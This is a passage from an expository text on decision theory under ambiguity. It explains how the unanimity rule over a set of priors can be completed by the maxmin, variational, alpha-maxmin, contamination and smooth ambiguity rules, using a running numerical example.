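Any continuous completion of the unanimity rule must value f somewhere between 1.3 and 3.4, its lowest and highest expected utility over C. Choosing a point in that range takes a further principle. Under the best-known one, which Gilboa and colleagues call *caution*, the person ranks a constant act at least as high as an uncertain act unless every prior supports the uncertain one. Caution and consistency together require the lowest value in the range, so the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the prior set. Economists call this the *maxmin rule* because it maximises the minimum.

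The rule predates this argument. Abraham Wald introduced it into statistics, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it in 1989 from axioms on a single complete ranking. Their derivation yields a set of priors that fits the person's choices, but unlike the argument from caution and consistency, it does not connect that set to what the person can prove.

In an earlier version of their paper, Gilboa and colleagues compare the procedure to criminal law. A court convicts only on proof of guilt and acquits when there is no proof either way. Caution similarly favors a constant act when there is no proof either way. Civil courts have no such default, so they need some other way to settle a case that neither side can prove.

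### How two conditions fix every value

Gilboa and colleagues consider a person whose firm judgements follow the unanimity rule with a prior set C. They assume that the completed ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, respects improvements in every state, and does not treat all acts as equally good. They also assume *constant independence*, meaning that mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. They prove that, under these assumptions, the two rankings satisfy consistency and caution exactly when the completed ranking is the maxmin rule with the same set C and the same utilities.

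The core of the proof compares f with constant acts. Under p2, f is worth 1.3, so the priors do not all rank f at least as high as a sure 1.31, and caution makes the sure 1.31 at least as good as f. The same holds for every constant act worth more than 1.3, so the value of f cannot exceed 1.3. Every prior in C gives f an expected utility of at least 1.3, so consistency requires the person to rank f at least as high as a sure 1.3. The value of f is therefore exactly 1.3.

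The same steps give h a value of 0.6, its worst case, and g a value of 2, its constant payoff, so g ranks first, f second and h last. Caution does not apply directly to the comparison of f with h because neither is constant. But f is better than a sure 1, which is better than h, so f ranks above h by transitivity.

This is also the order under p2, a worst prior for both f and h. But no single prior reproduces the rule for all acts, because the rule assigns 1.3 to each of (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), while their expected utilities average 2 under any single prior.

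Given constant independence, consistency ensures that the priors behind the person's choices all belong to C, but it lets the person ignore some priors in C. For example, someone who uses only the priors that give each state at least 0.2 would value f at 1.6 and prefer it to a sure 1.5. Caution rules this out because f is worth less than 1.5 under p2. Adding caution therefore requires the person to use every prior in C.

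The pessimism comes entirely from caution. Suppose the person instead ranks an uncertain act at least as high as a constant one unless every prior supports the constant act. Reversing the proof then shows that each act is judged by its best case, so f comes first with 3.4, h second with 2.7 and g last with 2. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) calls this condition "Abandon" and the resulting preferences "reckless". It applies both conditions to a different incomplete ranking, which places each act between a lower and an upper bound made from simpler acts. There too, caution selects the most uncertainty-averse completion.

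### Breaking ties in favour of certainty

Consistency and caution alone allow a ranking that treats a sure 2 and a sure 3 as equally good. Suppose someone judges acts by their worst case but counts any worst case above 2 as 2. Their ranking satisfies both conditions and has this tie. Constant independence rules it out, because the tie would have to remain when each option is mixed half and half with a sure 0. The mixtures are a sure 1 and a sure 1.5, and this person prefers the second.

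Gilboa and colleagues also offer a stronger condition, *default to certainty*. If an act has lower expected utility than a constant act under at least one prior, the person must strictly prefer the constant act. This also applies when both acts are constant. A sure 2 is worse than a sure 3 under every prior, so the person must strictly prefer the 3.

With this condition, the theorem no longer needs constant independence, respect for improvements in every state, or the assumption that some act is better than another. The completed ranking only has to be complete, transitive and continuous. To see why, take a constant act x that ties with f. If f were worth less than x under any prior, default to certainty would make x strictly better, which would break the tie. So f is worth at least as much as x under every prior, and x is worth at most 1.3. If x were worth less, say 1.25, consistency would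 rank f at least as high as a sure 1.3, which is strictly better than x, and this would also break the tie. So x is worth 1.3.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, use this version to describe a government that takes advice from experts. The experts have the same utilities but disagree about probabilities, as epidemiologists did in March 2020 about how far the coronavirus would spread. If they all favour a lockdown over herd immunity, or the reverse, the government follows them. If they disagree, it applies a precautionary principle and judges each policy by the opinion of the expert most pessimistic about it, who may differ from policy to policy. Bastianello and colleagues consider picking one expert instead, but see no objective way to identify the best. Their main concern is that the government may regret its choice when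 new information arrives.

Default to certainty reduces the number of axioms needed but demands more of the person. Compared with a sure 1.31, f is at most 0.01 worse and as much as 2.09 better. Caution allows the person to be indifferent between the two, but default to certainty requires a strict preference for the sure amount. Gilboa and colleagues regard consistency as essential to their interpretation, and they consider even caution, which is weaker than default to certainty, much more demanding than consistency.

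### Why hedging breaks independence

The maxmin rule satisfies constant independence but not full independence. For example, if the prior set contains every distribution over two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie with a worst case of 0. Mixing each half and half with (1, 0) breaks the tie, because the first stays at 0 while the second rises to ½.

The tie breaks because the two acts fear different things. The worst prior for (1, 0) is certain of the second state, and the worst prior for (0, 1) is certain of the first. No prior is both, so the mixture cannot suffer both worst cases at once. If m(a) is the lowest expected utility of a, then in general

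m(½a + ½b) ≥ ½m(a) + ½m(b),

with equality when some prior is worst for both acts. For example, f and h are both at their worst under p2. Their equal mixture, (3.5, 0.5, 2), has a worst case of 0.95, exactly halfway between 1.3 and 0.6, so mixing them hedges nothing. Every prior is worst for a constant act, since they all give it the same value. This is why mixing with a constant act never changes the ranking.

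The inequality also implies *uncertainty aversion*: a person who is indifferent between two acts finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler had to assume this in 1989, whereas here it follows from caution.

A critic can reply that the person declared the two bets equivalent and should stand by that judgement. Gilboa and colleagues answer, as they do for other violations of independence, that a judgement made only to fill a gap in the person's preferences comes with no proof from which other preferences could be derived.

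This answer raises the harder question of why the same person must apply transitivity to rankings that were just as arbitrary. Gilboa and colleagues answer that making a choice involves some commitment, and that anyone caught in a cycle will be in trouble however casually they made each choice. The hedger has a reason for treating the mixtures differently, because one of them is free of uncertainty. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what would embarrass people, which Gilboa and colleagues accept is an empirical matter.

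The same test applies to uncertainty aversion. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a policymaker who turns down a free hedge. A consultant warns the policymaker that liking uncertainty is fine for a gambler but looks bad in a public figure, an argument that presumably would not persuade a gambler.

### Whether the rule is too extreme

Critics of the maxmin rule object that it lets a single far-fetched prior decide. In a choice between f and a sure 1.2, the rule picks f when each state has a probability of at least 0.1, because f is then worth at least 1.3. If the floor drops to 0.05, the worst case of f falls to 1.15 and the rule picks the sure 1.2. Yet f is better under every prior that gives the first state a probability above one fifteenth, and they make up about 96 per cent of the larger triangle of priors. Under the remaining 4 per cent, f falls short by at most 0.05, while under (0.9, 0.05,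 0.05) it is better by 2.5.

The comparison of areas shows how little of the set the rule uses, but area is not probability. Someone willing to weight the priors by area could average them into a single prior.

Gilboa and colleagues give a more extreme case. A person with no information considers an act that yields 1 in every state except one, where it yields a tiny loss, say 0.01. The act is better than a sure 0 under every prior that gives the bad state a probability below 0.99, but the rule still selects the sure 0.

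Their reply relies on the preference reading of the prior set, under which C need not contain every prior the evidence allows. Someone who accepts the near-certain gain has a set that leaves out the extreme priors. Someone who values f at 1.3 has a set in which the lowest probability of the first state is 0.1, even if the evidence would permit 0.05.

That works for the 1989 theory, where C only has to fit the person's choices. It works less well once C also defines what the person can prove. Suppose the evidence sets the floor at 0.05 but the person uses 0.1 for choices. If caution holds, the unanimity rule must also use 0.1, so the person would claim a proof that f is at least as good as a sure 1.2. Anyone could refute the claim by pointing to a prior the evidence has not excluded. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution makes the two sets the same when the unanimity ranking stands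 for what the evidence supports.

They can still argue that what counts as hard evidence is subjective. A stricter or looser standard for excluding priors gives a different C, which the person can use for both proofs and choices. This restores the theorem but doesn't answer the objection about the edge. If one standard sets the lower bound at 0.1 and another sets it at 0.05, the choice of standard determines whether f beats a sure 1.2.

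Expected utility has thresholds too, and a shift of 0.02 in a single prior was enough to move f from first place to last. But with a single prior, the ranking depends on the probabilities that the person finds most credible, whereas under the maxmin rule it depends on those that the person came closest to rejecting. The reply that a person can always hold a smaller set of priors therefore answers the objection that the rule is absurdly timid, but not the objection that the least credible members of the set have the most influence.

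### Penalising implausible priors

A natural remedy is to keep every prior in C but let the less plausible ones count for less. *Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, do this with a penalty c(p) for each prior:

V(a) = the lowest value of Eₚ(a) + c(p) over all p in C.

The penalty is never negative and is zero for at least one prior. Adding it to the expected utility under an implausible prior raises the total, so that prior is less likely to set the minimum. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the result as a penalised worst case. If the penalty is zero throughout C, the rule is the maxmin rule. A high penalty here makes it harder for a prior to count against a choice, whereas in the penalised version of the some-prior rule it made it harder for a prior to justify one.

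Suppose the person finds equal probabilities most plausible, and sets c(p) at five times the sum of the squared distances of the three probabilities from one third. The penalised value of f is now lowest at about (0.13, 0.43, 0.43), where the expected utility is 1.4 and the penalty is 0.3, so f is worth 1.7. This prior is inside C, so lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.05 does not change the value of f, and f beats a sure 1.2 with either floor.

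| Act | Maxmin value | Penalised value | Penalised value with all utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.01 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| h | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The ranking of f and h also changes. The maxmin rule ranks f above h because within C the probability of the second state can rise to 0.8, but that of the first can fall only to 0.1. The penalty makes both extremes matter less, and the two acts tie.

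Doubling every utility breaks the tie. The expected utilities double but the penalties do not, so the extreme priors matter again and f moves ahead of h. This violates constant independence, because mixing the doubled acts half and half with a sure 0 gives back f and h. Variational preferences satisfy a weaker requirement. If two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, replacing that constant act with another, in the same proportion, does not change the ranking. Adding the same amount to every utility therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, but rescaling the utilities may change it.

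As the stakes rise further, the penalties become negligible and the rule approaches the maxmin rule. At twenty times the original stakes, the alternative to f is a sure 24. The value of f is 26.4 if the floor is 0.1 and 23.6 if the floor is 0.05, so the choice again depends on where the set of priors ends. A penalty of this kind protects small decisions from far-fetched priors but protects large ones much less, which may suit someone worried about catastrophes.

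### Which conditions have to give way

Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, shows how uncertainty averse rankings can complete the unanimity rule. Like Gilboa and colleagues, Cerreia-Vioglio starts with a unanimity ranking based on C and a complete ranking consistent with it. The paper argues that caution is so restrictive because it both ties the priors used in choices to the priors used in proofs and makes the person respond to them in the most pessimistic way. Cerreia-Vioglio aims to keep the first requirement but relax the second.

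Relaxing only caution or only constant independence still gives the maxmin rule. If the person keeps caution, the short proof above still works, because it doesn't involve mixing uncertain acts. Cerreia-Vioglio proves that independence among constant acts is then enough to give the maxmin rule.

The other half requires *weak caution*. For any constant act x, consider the acts that the priors do not unanimously support against x. Weak caution says that the person ranks some constant act y, itself at least as good as x, at least as high as all of these acts. Caution is the special case in which y is x. Weak caution lets the person rank these acts above x, but not above y.

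Suppose a person satisfies constant independence and values f at 1.45, above its worst-case value of 1.3. Subtracting 1.4 in every state gives (2.6, −0.4, −0.4), which the person must value at 0.05, although it is worth −0.1 under p2. Constant independence also applies when the act is multiplied by any positive number, so the person values a thousandfold version at 50, although it is worth −100 under p2. With larger multiples, the person's valuation grows without limit. None of these acts is at least as good as a sure 0 under every prior, so the person violates weak caution. Any value for f above 1.3 leads to the same contradiction.

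Variational preferences can satisfy weak caution because the penalty does not grow with the stakes. In the example above, no prior in C has a penalty above 1.64. If an act's expected utility is below x under some prior in C, the act's value is therefore below x + 1.64, which is the limit weak caution requires.

Weak caution still forbids ignoring a prior altogether. For the person who uses only the priors that give each state at least 0.2, an act worth 7 in the first state and −1 in the others has a worst case of 0.6, but it is worth −0.2 under p2. This person violates weak caution because multiplying the act's payoffs raises that worst case without limit. Every prior in C must matter once the stakes are high enough, which is how the theorem recovers the same C from both rankings.

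An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (2011), contains a separate theorem for variational preferences, in which y must exceed x by the same amount for every x. It also works out a penalty based on relative entropy, a statistical distance. The relative entropy of p from a reference prior q is the sum, over states, of p times the logarithm of p/q. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.15 for (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and 0.46 for p1.

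Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had used this distance in two ways. One rule takes the worst case over all priors within a fixed distance of q and treats them all alike. The other has no cut-off but adds a penalty proportional to each prior's distance from q. *Constrained multiplier preferences*, which Cerreia-Vioglio credits to Wang, combine the cut-off with the penalty. The person becomes more averse to uncertainty if the cut-off distance increases or the penalty rises more slowly with distance. The cut-off determines what the person can prove, and the penalty affects only the choices the person can't settle by proof.

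### The general class

Cerreia-Vioglio's main theorem covers a wider family, *uncertainty-averse preferences*, in which the adjustment for an implausible prior p can depend on t, the act's expected utility under p. The value of an act is the lowest value of G(t, p) over the priors p in C, where the function G increases with t. In the variational case G(t, p) is t + c(p), and in the maxmin case it is t.

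The wider family does not require that adding the same amount to every utility leave the ranking unchanged. In the variational example, f is worth 1.7 and ranks below a sure 1.8, and it still ranks below if both improve by 10 in every state. Someone with preferences in the wider family may then switch to f, because uncertainty worries them less when even the bad outcomes are good.

| Completed ranking | What a prior contributes | Independence required | Link to the unanimity rule |
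|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Its expected utility | When mixing with constant acts | Consistency and caution |
| Variational | Expected utility plus a penalty | When mixing with constant acts in a fixed proportion | Consistency and weak caution |
| Uncertainty-averse | Any increasing function of expected utility that may differ between priors | Among constant acts only | Consistency and weak caution |

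Cerreia-Vioglio has to assume uncertainty aversion for the two wider classes because weak caution no longer implies it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) still presents the models in this order, with variational preferences avoiding the maxmin rule's extreme caution and the uncertainty-averse class unifying them.

The theorem also assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. If there is a best possible outcome, it can serve as y for every x, and weak caution excludes nothing. A person whose utilities cannot exceed 10 could use the smaller prior set with a floor of 0.2 and still satisfy every condition that links the two rankings. Outcomes have limits in most practical decisions, so weak caution does less than it appears to do to ensure that the person's choices reflect all the priors in C.

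This flexibility has another drawback. Under caution, the set C and the utilities determine the value of every act, so two people who can prove the same things must choose alike, apart from ties. Under weak caution they can choose differently, because C does not determine the penalties. Suppose a person finds p1 the most plausible prior and sets the penalty at three times the amount by which the probability of the first state falls short of 0.8. Every prior in C then gives f a penalised value of 3.4, which is the value of f in its best case. This person satisfies consistency, weak caution and uncertainty aversion, and prefers f to a sure 3.3, although f is worth only 1.3 under p2 and p3.

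## Completing by weighing the priors or narrowing the set

Under caution, a person values each act at its worst case, while weak caution permits valuing f even at its best case. Some completions lie between these extremes and need only one or two numbers besides the prior set C. A person can weigh each act's worst case against its best case, pull all the priors towards a favoured one, choose a single prior, or take a vote among the rankings consistent with the priors.

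### Weighing the worst case against the best

The *alpha-maxmin rule* values an act at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over C:

V(a) = α × (lowest expected utility of a) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility of a).

A weight of 1 on the worst case gives the maxmin rule, and a weight of 0 ranks acts by their best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the idea in February 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities for the states. The original rule therefore takes a weighted average of an act's utility in its best and worst states. Later versions replaced the states with priors.

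In the running example, f is worth 3.4 − 2.1α, g is worth 2 and h is worth 2.7 − 2.1α.

| Weight on the worst case | f | g | h | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.98 | 2 | 2.28 | f, h, g |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 2 | 1.65 | f, g, h |
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 2 | 1.02 | g, f, h |

The act g overtakes h when α reaches 1/3 and overtakes f when α reaches 2/3. The act f stays 0.7 ahead of h for every α, because its worst and best cases are both better by 0.7.

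These thresholds stay the same if the floor of 0.1 is replaced by any other floor below one third. If every state must have a probability of at least e, the value of f minus that of g is (1 − 3e)(2 − 3α), and the value of h minus that of g is (1 − 3e)(1 − 3α). Since 1 − 3e is positive when e is below one third, the signs of both differences depend only on α. Comparisons with constant acts other than g can still change with the floor.

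Every continuous completion of the unanimity rule values an act between its worst and best cases, but the weight on each case may vary from act to act. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, identify conditions under which the weights are the same for every act. Like Gilboa and colleagues, they combine a unanimity ranking of provable judgements with a complete ranking of choices that satisfies constant independence. They replace the caution condition with *security-potential dominance*.

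One act is more secure than another if it is provably at least as good as every constant act that the other is provably at least as good as. It has more potential if every constant act that is provably at least as good as it is also provably at least as good as the other. The condition requires the person to rank an act at least as high as any other that it matches or beats on both security and potential. The act f is provably at least as good as any sure amount up to 1.3, and h only up to 0.6. A sure amount must reach 3.4 to be provably at least as good as f, but only 2.7 for h. So the person must rank f at least as high as h. The condition does not settle f against g, because g is more secure and f has more potential.

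The weight cannot vary between acts. Subtracting 3.4 from f in every state and dividing by 2.1 gives about (0.29, −1.14, −1.14), whose expected utility over C ranges from −1 to 0. Subtracting 2.7 from h and dividing by 2.1 gives about (0.14, −1.29, 0.14), which has the same range. Security-potential dominance applies in both directions, so the two rescaled acts must tie. Constant independence lets us undo the rescaling, so f and h must have the same weight. The same argument works for any two acts whose expected utility varies over C.

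Bardier and colleagues derive the same rule from hope-and-prepare preferences, which rank one act above another when both its worst and best cases are better. Completing such a ranking while requiring constant independence gives the alpha-maxmin rule with one weight for all acts.

Frick and colleagues also discuss a result by Grant, Rich and Stecher, who use an equivalent dominance condition but assume less about the person's choices. Their rule, *ordinal Hurwicz expected utility*, is more general than a weighted average. For example, a person could value an act at the square root of the product of its worst and best cases. Then f is worth 2.10, and the person prefers a sure 2.2. If both improve by 10 in every state, f is worth 12.31, and the person prefers it to a sure 12.2. Constant independence rules out such reversals, so the single weight depends on that condition as much as on dominance.

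The maxmin rule never ranks a mixture of two tied acts below the acts themselves, but the alpha-maxmin rule can. The acts f = (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) tie at every weight, and both are at their worst under p3. Their even mixture, (2.5, 2.5, 1), has the same worst case, 1.3, but its best case falls from 3.4 to 2.35, so anyone with a weight below 1 prefers either act to the mixture. The acts h = (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) are both at their best under p3. Their even mixture, (1.5, 1.5, 3), keeps the best case of 2.7 and raises the worst from 0.6 to 1.65, so anyone with a weight above 0 prefers the mixture. A person with a weight strictly between 0 and 1 therefore prefers to hedge in the second case but not in the first.

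### Why choices alone do not reveal the weight

Choices do not cleanly separate a person's attitude to uncertainty from the uncertainty the person perceives, although economists often read α as the first and the prior set as the second. *Ever since Ellsberg* also notes this problem. Suppose one person uses the maxmin rule over C, and another uses a weight of 0.9 over a wider, six-sided set in which the probability of each state runs from 0.0125 to 0.8875. For the second person, the expected utility of f ranges from 1.0375 to 3.6625, so the value of f is 0.9 × 1.0375 + 0.1 × 3.6625 = 1.3. The first person gives f the same value, and the two also agree on the value of every other act.

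Frick and colleagues describe all the matches of this kind. Apart from weights of exactly ½, both weights must lie on the same side of ½, and the weight nearer to ½ goes with the wider set. The wider set contains every point reached by starting at one prior in the narrower set and moving directly away from another by a fixed fraction of the distance between them. For weights of 1 and 0.9, the fraction is one eighth. Because these points must be probability distributions, the maxmin rule over C has equivalents only for weights from 8/9 to 1.

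With a weight of exactly ½, a person's choices may show no sign that they had more than one prior. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is 1/3 and that of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Someone who weighs the two ends equally values a bet on blue at 1/3, the same as a bet on red, and always chooses as if each colour had a probability of 1/3. Whenever the prior set is symmetric about one of its members, equal weights lead to the same choices as using that member alone. The usual choices in Ellsberg's problem require more weight on the lower probability. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* explains the choices this way but argues that unequal weights are irrational.

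A few of the person's provable judgements are enough to remove the ambiguity. Suppose a person can prove that a bet paying 1 in the first state is at least as good as a sure 0.1, and that a sure 0.8 is at least as good as the bet, but can prove nothing about sure amounts in between. If the person values the bet at 0.275 when forced to choose, the weight on the lower limit must be (0.8 − 0.275)/0.7 = 0.75. Frick and colleagues show that, once the weight is known and differs from ½, the choices determine the whole set. They can then compare the weights of people whose sets differ. Someone whose provable limits are 0.2 and 0.6, and who values the bet at 0.4, has a weight of 0.5 and is less concerned with security than the first person.

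An observer who instead tried to recover the set from choices alone, by taking their rational core, would find too few priors. With a weight of 0.75, an act's value is its expected utility under a mixture of three parts of its worst prior and one part of its best. A mixture of two different corners of C is never a corner, so the core uses C with its corners cut off, and no prior in it gives any state more than 0.625. Frick and colleagues cite a proof that, with finitely many states, requiring the set to match the core leaves only the maxmin rule, its best-case counterpart and expected utility.

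Their result also makes up for a gap in the theory, since in 2021 they knew of no axioms on choices alone that characterise the rule for every prior set without fixing the weight in advance. They credit Hartmann with a characterisation that starts from a given weight other than ½. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) cites Hartmann's published version as the rule's foundation and uses the rule to study how a trader with mixed attitudes to uncertainty affects asset prices.

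### Averaging acts or averaging differences

With equal weights, the alpha-maxmin rule resembles pairwise minimax regret, since both average a lowest and a highest value. The alpha-maxmin rule averages the lowest and highest values of each act and then compares the results, whereas pairwise minimax regret averages the lowest and highest values of the difference between the two acts.

If one of the acts is constant, subtracting it shifts every expected utility by the same amount, so the alpha-maxmin rule and pairwise regret agree. Under both, f is as good as a sure 2.35 and h is as good as a sure 1.65. When the person compares f with h directly, the alpha-maxmin rule ranks f ahead by 0.7, but pairwise regret ranks h ahead, with an averaged difference of 0.35.

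The alpha-maxmin rule assigns one number to each act, so it cannot cycle. It violates independence because those numbers depend on which priors are best and worst for each act, and mixing in a third act can change which priors those are. For example, mixing f and h each half and half with (0, 3, 0) gives acts worth 1.325 and 1.5, so the mixture with h is now better.

Pairwise regret avoids this reversal because, like the other panel rules of Nakamura and Yanagita, it satisfies independence. But it produces the cycle among f, g and h, because the averaged differences cannot be derived by assigning each act a single number.

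### Narrowing the set

The general alpha-maxmin rule allows one set of priors for worst cases and another for best cases. If the second set contains only one prior p, the best case is simply the expected utility under p. The result is the *contamination rule*:

V(a) = (1 − ε) × (expected utility of a under p) + ε × (lowest expected utility of a over C).

In *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, Kopylov (2009) derives the rule for someone who expects to learn more before the states are revealed. C contains the beliefs this person may come to hold, p is the present belief, and ε measures how much uncertainty about future beliefs affects choices today. The person firmly prefers one act to another if they would commit to it now even when they could wait, and these firm preferences follow the unanimity rule. Someone who will soon learn the composition of Ellsberg's urn would wait before choosing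 between red and blue, but would immediately choose "blue or yellow" over red.

If the central prior is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), then f is worth 2.2 − 0.9ε, g is worth 2 and h is worth 2.1 − 1.5ε.

| Weight ε on the worst case | f | g | h | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.1 | f, h, g |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2 | 1.95 | f, g, h |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.35 | g, f, h |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.6 | g, f, h |

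The act g overtakes h once ε passes 1/15, and overtakes f once it passes 2/9.

The same values come from applying the maxmin rule to a smaller set, the triangle formed by moving every prior in C towards p until a fraction ε of its distance from p remains. At ε = ½ its corners are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.25, 0.55, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.2, 0.55). The lowest probability of the first state is then 0.25, so f has value 1.75, as in the table. At ε = 2/9 the lowest probability is exactly one third, so f and g are equally good.

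Consistency, constant independence and uncertainty aversion alone would allow the person to use a smaller set of almost any shape. Kopylov adds an axiom, *cautious independence*, based on the security a mixture gains, which is how far its worst case exceeds the average of its parts' worst cases. If a is at least as good as b, and mixing a with c gains at least as much security as mixing b with c in the same proportion, then the mixture of a and c must be at least as good as the mixture of b and c.

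When f and h are each mixed half and half with (0, 3, 3), both gain 1.05, so the person must still prefer the mixture with f. When they are mixed with (0, 3, 0), f gains nothing and h gains 1.05, so the person may switch to the mixture with h. At ε = ½ the person does switch, because the mixture with f is worth 1.175 and the mixture with h is worth 1.5. Cautious independence thus permits violations of independence only where the less preferred act becomes a better hedge.

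Kopylov proves that, under the axiom, every edge of the set behind the person's choices is parallel to an edge of C. This smaller set is therefore a copy of C, scaled by ε around the fixed point p. For instance, someone who uses only the priors that give each state a probability of at least 0.2 has shrunk C towards equal probabilities with ε = 4/7.

Here too, choices alone do not reveal a person's set of priors or the rule that completes their preferences. Someone who applies the maxmin rule over C assigns the same values as someone who considers every distribution possible and uses a contamination rule, with weight 0.3 on the expected value under equal probabilities and 0.7 on the worst state. The second person values f at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 and h at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6. However, only the first person can prove that f is better than a sure 1.2.

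If the firm preferences are known, one can calculate ε and p from two numbers for an event and two for its opposite. Suppose a person who must rank bets worth 1 against sure amounts would give up at most 0.25 for a bet on the first state and at most 0.4 for a bet against it. Suppose also that, when able to wait, the person would commit to giving up at most 0.1 and 0.2 for the same bets. Then ε is (1 − 0.25 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.5, and the central probability of the first state is (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4. Kopylov warns that small measurement errors can distort the results when ε is close to 1.

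Ellsberg had suggested the same formula for the urn, with an estimated distribution in place of p and a degree of confidence in place of 1 − ε. If p gives the three colours equal probabilities, any ε above zero produces the usual choices. A bet on blue is worth (1 − ε)/3, less than a bet on red, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth less than one on "blue or yellow". This works only if every prior in C gives red its known probability. If C contains every distribution, the person ranks bets by the probabilities of their events under p, apart from events that are certain or impossible. That ranking can't produce Ellsberg's choices, because no single prior fits them.

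The ranking depends mostly on the choice of centre, p. If p gives each state one third, f is worth 2 − 0.7ε and h is worth 2 − 1.4ε, so g wins for every ε above zero. Moving less than 0.07 of probability to the first state raises the threshold below which f beats g from ε = 0 to ε = 2/9. Someone who can defend (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) as the centre has information that C does not include. Without such a defence, the choice of centre is as arbitrary as the choice of a single prior, though a positive ε limits the damage.

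Narrowing the set also violates caution. When ε = ½, the person prefers f to a sure 1.7, although f is worth only 1.3 under p2 and p3. If C records the evidence, only confidence in p can justify this preference.

### One prior, picked or averaged

At ε = 0 the contamination rule ranks acts by expected utility under p. The provable ranking may still leave some pairs of acts unranked, but the person disregards these gaps when forced to choose. Among continuous completions, only those that rank acts by expected utility under a single prior keep independence.

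A person can pick the prior directly or average the priors in C. If three advisers hold p1, p2 and p3, weights of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 give the average (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Equal weights give each state probability one third, which makes all three acts worth 2.

That tie hides the fact that g is worth 2 under every prior, while the values of f and h depend heavily on the prior. It also breaks as soon as g improves slightly, even with no new information about the first state. Calling f and g equally good is a precise judgement that C does not support, even though it looks like the most neutral one available.

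Averaging evenly does not determine the prior either, since the result depends on what the person averages over. Averaging evenly over the area of the triangle C gives the first state a probability of one third. Averaging evenly over the possible probabilities of the first state, from 0.1 to 0.8, gives 0.45, and f is then worth 2.35. Someone interested only in whether the first state occurs might find the second method just as natural.

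The restricted principles of Danan and colleagues and of Kurata and Nakamura do not determine the weights either. They allow a group of the three advisers to adopt any prior in C, and so to rank f, g and h in any strict order.

### Averaging without losing the disagreement

*Smooth ambiguity preferences* attach weights to the priors but also depend on how much the priors disagree. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced them in 2005. Strzalecki (2013) places them among the models that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to uncertainty while keeping the machinery of expected utility. The person calculates an act's expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values using the weights, which economists call a *second-order belief*. The value of the act is the utility of the constant act with the same average.

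If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility under the average prior. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another, and the person dislikes disagreement among the priors. If the three advisers have equal weights and φ is the logarithm, the value of an act is the cube root of the product of its three expected utilities.

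- f is worth the cube root of 3.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, about 1.79.
- g is worth 2.
- h is worth the cube root of 2.7 × 0.6 × 2.7, about 1.64.

There is no longer a tie between f and h. Their expected utilities have the same variance across the three priors, but h has one very poor result and f has one very good one. The logarithm penalises the poor result more than it rewards the good one. More sharply curved functions move the value towards the worst case. With φ(x) = −1/x¹⁰, f is worth 1.35 and h is worth 0.67, close to their maxmin values of 1.3 and 0.6.

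The example also shows that averaging the priors discards information about how they differ. A person who is certain of equal probabilities and a person who gives each adviser one third of the weight have the same average prior, but the first values f at 2 and the second at 1.79.

Because every corner of C has some weight, this ranking keeps all the strict judgements of the unanimity rule. Like the other rules that take account of disagreement, it gives up independence. The person prefers a sure 1.9 to f, but the preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with (0, 3, 3), because the mixture with f is a sure 2 and the other is worth about 1.88. With the logarithm, constant independence fails as well. A sure 1.85 beats f, but when both improve by 10 in every state, f plus 10 is worth 11.96 and beats a sure 11.85.

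The main objection is that someone who could not name one probability for the first state must now supply weights over all the priors in C, as well as a curve. *Ever since Ellsberg* raises a related problem in testing the model. The model's predictions depend jointly on the utilities, φ and the second-order belief, none of which an observer can see. Even if φ and the belief are known, the predictions are still nonlinear in the utilities.

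Kopylov's contamination rule can use less of the information in a second-order belief. The central prior p can be the average of the priors in C under the person's second-order belief, with the worst case added at weight ε. Two people with the same ε then choose alike if their second-order beliefs have the same average and the same range. Disagreement among the priors affects the choice only through the worst case.

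### Letting the completions vote

The last approach counts rankings instead of using probabilities. It grew out of *prospectism*, the philosopher Caspar Hare's proposal that a person may choose an option if at least one completion of their preferences ranks it first. Like the some-prior rule, this permits a person to swap g⁺ for f and then f for g, at a sure loss. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that a theory of rationality should not permit this. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) responds by counting each completion's ranking as a vote.

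Since g⁺ must rank above g, three strict orders of the three acts are possible. From best to worst, they are g⁺, f, g; f, g⁺, g; and g⁺, g, f. Kaivanto illustrates the vote with the Borda rule, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. The act g⁺ receives five points, f three and g one, so the person keeps g⁺.

This vote cannot produce a cycle, because each act has a single score and ranking by score is transitive. To protect a sequence of choices, Kaivanto also requires that the person not switch voting rules along the way and that the rule not pick winners or break ties at random.

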